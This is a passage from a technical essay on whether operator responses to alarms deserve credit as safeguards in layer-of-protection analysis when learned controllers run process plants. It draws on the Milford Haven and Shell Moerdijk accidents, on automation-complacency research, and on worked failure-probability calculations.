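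Time is the easiest condition to check. Suppose the separator has a cross-section of 4 square metres, and its low-level alarm sounds when 1 metre of liquid remains above the outlet. If liquid leaves through the failed valve 0.5 cubic metres a minute faster than it comes in, gas reaches the outlet eight minutes after the alarm. That may be enough for an operator who can close a shutdown valve from the control room, but probably not for one who has to find a hand valve outside. If a clamp on the outlet valve limited the excess flow to 0.1 cubic metres a minute, the operator would have 40 minutes.

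Sending somebody outside also changes the rest of the calculation. If responding to an alarm means going into the danger area, Bridges and colleagues advise analysts to assume that someone is certain to be there. They mention an incident at a shift change in which operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers from two shifts were all there troubleshooting the problem.

They also require a safeguard's failure probability to cover everything that could stop it working. For an alarm, this includes the sensor, the operator and the valve the operator closes. If these fail 3%, 10% and 2% of the time, the safeguard fails about 14% of the time, so it reduces risk by less than the factor of ten credited to it.

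Bridges and colleagues report that most companies they deal with know they must test equipment, but have no programme for testing how people respond to critical alarms. They consider such tests essential for claiming any credit for a human response, though specialists still disagree about how specific and how frequent the tests should be. In their view, the industry's 2015 guidebook doesn't explain how to measure the probability that a human response will fail. Their finding about companies comes from consulting work, without a count, but they have seen a great many LOPAs.

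A company could get its own figure from drills. By the rule used earlier for fault-free years, about 30 drills without a miss would support a failure probability below 0.1. With five shifts and one drill per shift every three months, that would take a year and a half. Two misses in 30 would be an observed failure rate of 7%, but consistent with a true rate of nearly 20%. Operators who expect a drill will probably do better than operators on a quiet night, so the results are likely to be optimistic.

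Finally, a LOPA scenario may count each work group, such as an operations shift, only once. If an operator starts an upset by entering a wrong set point, the analyst can't also credit that shift with catching it. The same problem arises when a learned controller only advises, because an operator who accepts a bad suggestion helps cause the upset they were supposed to prevent.

### Three faults as an operator sees them

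An operator's chance of noticing a fault depends on what the screen shows. The table compares three faults that a worksheet might record in the same words.

| Fault | Controller outputs | Readings | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output stuck at a limit | 0% or 100% | Moving away from the set point | An ordinary high or low alarm |
| Sensor drifting while its loop works | Close to normal | On the set point | A second sensor |
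| Multivariable controller sending plausible but wrong values | All within their usual ranges | Normal at first, then several move slowly | Knowledge of what the outputs should be |

An output stuck at a limit is the fault best suited to an alarm. Feltoe regards the drifting sensor as the worst case.

Comparing the flows into and out of the vessel is unlikely to reveal the drift. Suppose the separator's level falls by half a metre over a month while the reading stays at 50%, and the vessel loses 2 cubic metres of liquid. At 2 cubic metres a minute, 86,400 cubic metres pass through it in that time, so the imbalance is about 0.002%, far too small for flow meters to detect. A second level sensor would easily show the half-metre difference.

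When a multivariable controller sends wrong values, the readings may all be correct, and the operator has nothing simple to compare those values with. On a level loop, the outlet valve opening while the level is low is obviously wrong. When 13 valves move at once, each movement may have a good reason that depends on readings elsewhere in the unit.

Operators at Yokkaichi noticed when the AI moved valves in ways they had not thought of, and phoned a manager to ask whether they could switch it off. Nothing in the published interview suggests that the AI was wrong on those occasions. An operator who makes several such calls could reasonably conclude that odd movements are normal for this controller, and would then be less likely to question one that was wrong.

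### Faults that the controller makes up for

A working controller can also hide a fault elsewhere in the plant by correcting for it. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Beginner Introduction* gives an example from aviation. On China Airlines flight 006, the autopilot compensated for a fault in one engine until it reached its limits. The pilots received no warning and noticed only that the aircraft was turning slightly. When they disengaged the autopilot to fly by hand, the aircraft immediately went into a nosedive.

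A controller with integral action can hide the fouling in the earlier cooling jacket example in the same way. To see for how long, suppose the plant can cool the jacket no lower than 320 K and fouling removes 2% of the original heat transfer each month.

| Month | Heat transfer remaining | Jacket temperature | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 330 K | 350 K |
| 6 | 88% | 327.3 K | 350 K |
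| 12 | 76% | 323.7 K | 350 K |
| 16 | 68% | 320.6 K | 350 K |
| 20 | 60% | 320 K (limit) | 353.3 K or more |

An operator who watches the reactor temperature sees no change for 16 months. By the time the temperature starts to rise, the controller has no cooling left to add, and the extra heat may speed up the reaction. An alarm on the jacket temperature at 325 K would sound in month 10, more than six months before cooling reaches its limit.

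That alarm works because one output makes the whole correction. A multivariable controller can spread the correction across several outputs. If a fault needs a correction of 10 percentage points on one valve, five valves with the same effect could each move 2 points instead, and none of them would look unusual. An engineer would need an alarm on their combined effect, and few plants are likely to have one unless somebody thought of it during design.

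### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. During the recovery, liquid kept flowing into a debutaniser, the same kind of column as in Feltoe's worksheet, while its outlet valve was shut. The column filled, and liquid passed through the relief valves into the flare system, which could not handle it. About five hours after the storm, a flare pipe broke, and some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

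HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open. A HAZOP row for "outlet valve closed" would have covered the physical failure. But if the team had credited an operator checking the valve position on the screen as a safeguard, that safeguard would have relied on a false indication.

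In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. HSE concluded that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that the control panel graphics gave no overview of the process. It also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

The operators could have worked out that something was wrong with the valve, because the level should not have kept rising with the outlet open. Comparing the flows in and out should have shown that liquid was entering the column but almost none was leaving. This check is useless for a slowly drifting level sensor, but a blocked outlet produces a very large imbalance. To make the comparison, though, the operators had to collect readings from separate displays and then doubt the one that showed the valve open.

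The operators had five hours, which would satisfy almost any analyst's time requirement, but they lacked a correct indication and a manageable number of alarms. In its summary of the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends documenting the necessary response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what the control board operator can monitor. Adding a new alarm for every way a learned controller could go wrong would go against the second recommendation.

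Operators can also make the opposite mistake and disbelieve an instrument that is right. A commentary published by SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation, discusses a 2017 fire at an Esso plant. According to ExxonMobil's own report, the operators assumed that the flow meters were faulty, which may be why the shift did not investigate a trip. One question in the commentary is whether the same alarm had sounded wrongly in the weeks before. If it had, the operators' assumption was sensible, although it was wrong.

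### Shell Moerdijk, 2014

Unlike the operators at Milford Haven, who had a false indication, those at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, had several true ones but took them as normal. On 3 June 2014 they were restarting a unit after a catalyst change, and warmed its two reactors with liquid ethylbenzene, which Shell believed could not react with the catalyst.

The Dutch Safety Board investigated the accident and found that too little nitrogen and an unsteady flow of ethylbenzene had left parts of the catalyst dry (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk*, 2015). Ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst there, and no liquid carried the heat away. The resulting hot spots produced gas, but the reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots. The table shows how much time remained after each sign that operators could see in the control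 room.

| Time | Sign | Time until the reactor burst |
|---|---|---|
| 20:16 | Pressure difference across the second reactor starts to rise, later reaching 100 to 200 millibars instead of the usual 20 to 50 | About 2½ hours |
| 20:56 | Warming begins; levels and flows fluctuate and set off alarms | Nearly 2 hours |
| 22:16 | Automatic protection closes the gas outlet; pressure starts to rise slowly | 32 minutes |
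| 22:48 | Operator sees that the pressure is too high | 23 seconds |

In a LOPA, credit for the operator's response to high pressure would have been unjustified here, because nobody can diagnose and stop a runaway reaction in 23 seconds. An operator who responded to the closed gas outlet would have had half an hour. Whether the credit is justified therefore depends on which sign the operator is supposed to act on.

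The operators had reasons to carry on. Levels and flows had also fluctuated in earlier start-ups. The panel operator and the team leader were experienced in normal production, but neither had taken part in a start-up after a catalyst change, which happens only once every three or four years. The design called for warming at 30°C an hour, but the work instructions omitted this limit. The team chose 50°C an hour, and the first reactor went from 20°C to 130°C in two hours. When the warming seemed too slow, the operators added heat by hand. The shift that was supposed to catch the problem was also making it worse, so LOPA's rule about work groups would have ruled out any credit for the operators' response.

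Investigators disagree about how much the operators could have known. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid concludes that the combination of alarms, low flow and high pressure difference justified stopping, and that the operators had the means to do so. Shell trained its operators every three years to stabilise, slow down or stop a process that went outside its limits. Its policy allowed exceptions during start-up, but only if the operator fully understood why the process was outside its limits.

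Leveson, in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, warns against judging such decisions in hindsight, because what seems obvious after an accident is usually difficult or impossible to see beforehand. She adds in her 2026 paper that the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and that the control system, set up for normal production, gave them little or no help during start-up. She writes that management seemed to rely on operators to spot something strange without giving them the information or training they needed.

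Both accounts can be right. The operators could have known that the process was outside its limits, but not why this was dangerous, because nobody at the plant knew about the reaction. A written instruction to stop warming whenever the pressure difference passed a set limit, such as 100 millibars, would have worked without that knowledge. This is why LOPA requires a defined action and not just an alert operator.

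During a runaway at Shell's plant in Nanhai, China, in 2010, operators correctly suspected that ethylbenzene was responsible. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid found that Shell's investigation blamed a hydrogen leak instead and never examined the operators' explanation.

IChemE recommends that control systems keep a process stable during start-up as well as in steady operation. A learned controller, if well trained, might have kept the nitrogen and ethylbenzene flows steadier before the accident. But engineers who believed that ethylbenzene was harmless would have left the reaction out of the controller's training simulator, so the controller would have learned to warm the reactors as fast as that simulator allowed.

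### People who supervise reliable systems

Engineers have long worried about relying on operators in this way. In a review from the 1970s, Lees observed that designers usually study a control system's hardware in detail but rarely analyse what the operator is supposed to do. Operators nevertheless detected most instrument faults. The signs of a fault were often obvious, but in many situations they were not. He concluded that operators respond effectively in emergencies often enough to be very useful, but not often enough to be relied on for safety. Assuming that operators fail one time in ten seems consistent with that judgement, provided a trip backs up the operator.

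Reliable automation can make operators less watchful. In experiments published in 1993 by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, students steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the instruments. After about 20 minutes, students whose automatic system had been consistently reliable were much worse at detecting its failures than students whose system had varied in reliability. Students detected failures very well when monitoring the instruments was their only task. Students on a flight simulator are a poor stand-in for experienced plant operators, but the effect of having other tasks is relevant to control rooms, where operators nearly always have other things to do. In the reactor accident Kletz described, for example, they were busy with a gearbox.

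Leveson expects AI to make matters worse. She argues that operators increasingly supervise automation instead of controlling the process themselves, that supervision demands harder thinking, and that operators make mistakes because they are confused about the state of the plant. She offers no data on learned controllers to support this prediction.

A company could test the prediction on its own training simulator. Ten operators could each supervise the learned controller through several ordinary shifts while an instructor introduces a stuck output, a drifting sensor and a set of plausible but wrong outputs at unannounced times. The company would measure how often operators detected and dealt with each type of fault before the process reached its trip. I expect that proportion to be much lower for the last two faults than for the stuck output. If so, a single failure probability of 0.1 for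 all three would be wrong.

### Making a learned controller easier to watch

Supporters of learned controllers can reply that software could show operators more than a PID loop does. A predictive controller already calculates how it predicts the process will behave, so a screen could plot that prediction next to the actual readings. If the predicted level settles at 50% but the actual level is falling past 40%, the operator can see that something is wrong without understanding the network.

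Older evidence supports showing trends. Lees reports that chart recorders, which draw a reading's history on paper, had proved particularly valuable for detecting instrument faults that were not obvious. But a predicted trend would not reveal a drifting sensor. The controller predicts a reading of 50% and holds the reading there, so prediction and reading agree while the true level falls.

A warning that the plant has moved outside the training data, like the one the ENEOS developers wanted, addresses a different fault. Its value depends on how many false warnings come with the real ones. If the network has problems for 10 hours a year, and the warning catches nine of those hours but also sounds in 1% of the other 8,750, operators get about 88 hours of false warnings and nine hours of real ones, so only about one hour of warning in 11 is real. Operators might learn to ignore even this detector,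 which is fairly good by most standards. During a rare start-up like the one at Moerdijk, the warning would probably be on all the time.

With automatic fallback, nobody has to notice the warning. The software could switch the valves to ordinary PID loops as soon as the plant left the training range. The switch itself needs study, though. If the learned controller has been compensating for a fault, the PID loops take over a plant that is already close to its limits, much as the pilots of flight 006 took over an aircraft close to its limits. A fallback that freezes the outputs could repeat the accident in Kletz's reactor. At Moerdijk, the automatic protection that closed the gas outlet kept liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas that burst the reactor.

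The public accounts of the ENEOS and Yokogawa systems don't report how often such warnings or fallbacks have acted, or how operators responded. The case for these warnings and fallbacks rests more on sound engineering arguments than on results. Lees suggested a simpler measure that could be worth reviving. Operators who mostly watch a screen may have too little to do, so he proposed giving them regular checks for developing faults to do in quiet periods. With a learned controller, an operator might compare the network's valve positions with a written table of expected positions once a shift. This check would also keep operators in practice for manual control.

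### Alarms that read the controller's sensors

Even a well-rehearsed response fails if the alarm doesn't sound. LOPA doesn't allow credit for an alarm that relies on the controller's own sensor. A network that reads 930 sensors uses nearly every instrument on the unit, so this rule, taken literally, would disqualify almost every existing alarm.

The strict reading is more pessimistic than it needs to be. If the network sends a bad output while all its sensors are working, an alarm on any of those sensors still sounds. The alarm fails only if the trouble started in its own sensor. Let s be the proportion of controller failures that start there, and assume that the operator's response otherwise fails one time in ten. Then

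probability that the safeguard fails = s + (1 − s) × 0.1

| Controller | s | Safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
| PID level loop, using Anyakora's fault counts | About 2/3 | 70% of the time |
| Network that relies heavily on the alarm's sensor | 1/10 | 19% |
| Network that relies equally on 930 sensors | 1/930 | 10% |

A shared sensor can matter much less for a network than for a PID loop, but it isn't safe to assume that the bottom row applies, because a network that controls a level probably relies on the level sensor far more than on the other 929. The simulated sensor faults described earlier would show how much more.

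It is usually simpler to keep one level sensor out of the network's inputs and connect the alarm to that. The sensor needs its own connection to the vessel, because a blockage in a shared pipe would affect both instruments. A warning that the learned controller's software calculates from its own inputs should receive no credit as a safeguard, because whatever corrupts the controller's output may also corrupt the warning.

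The operator's action should be checked in the same way. If the response to a low-level alarm is to close the outlet valve from the screen, the command must reach the valve without passing through the network, and the network must not be able to reopen it a few seconds later.
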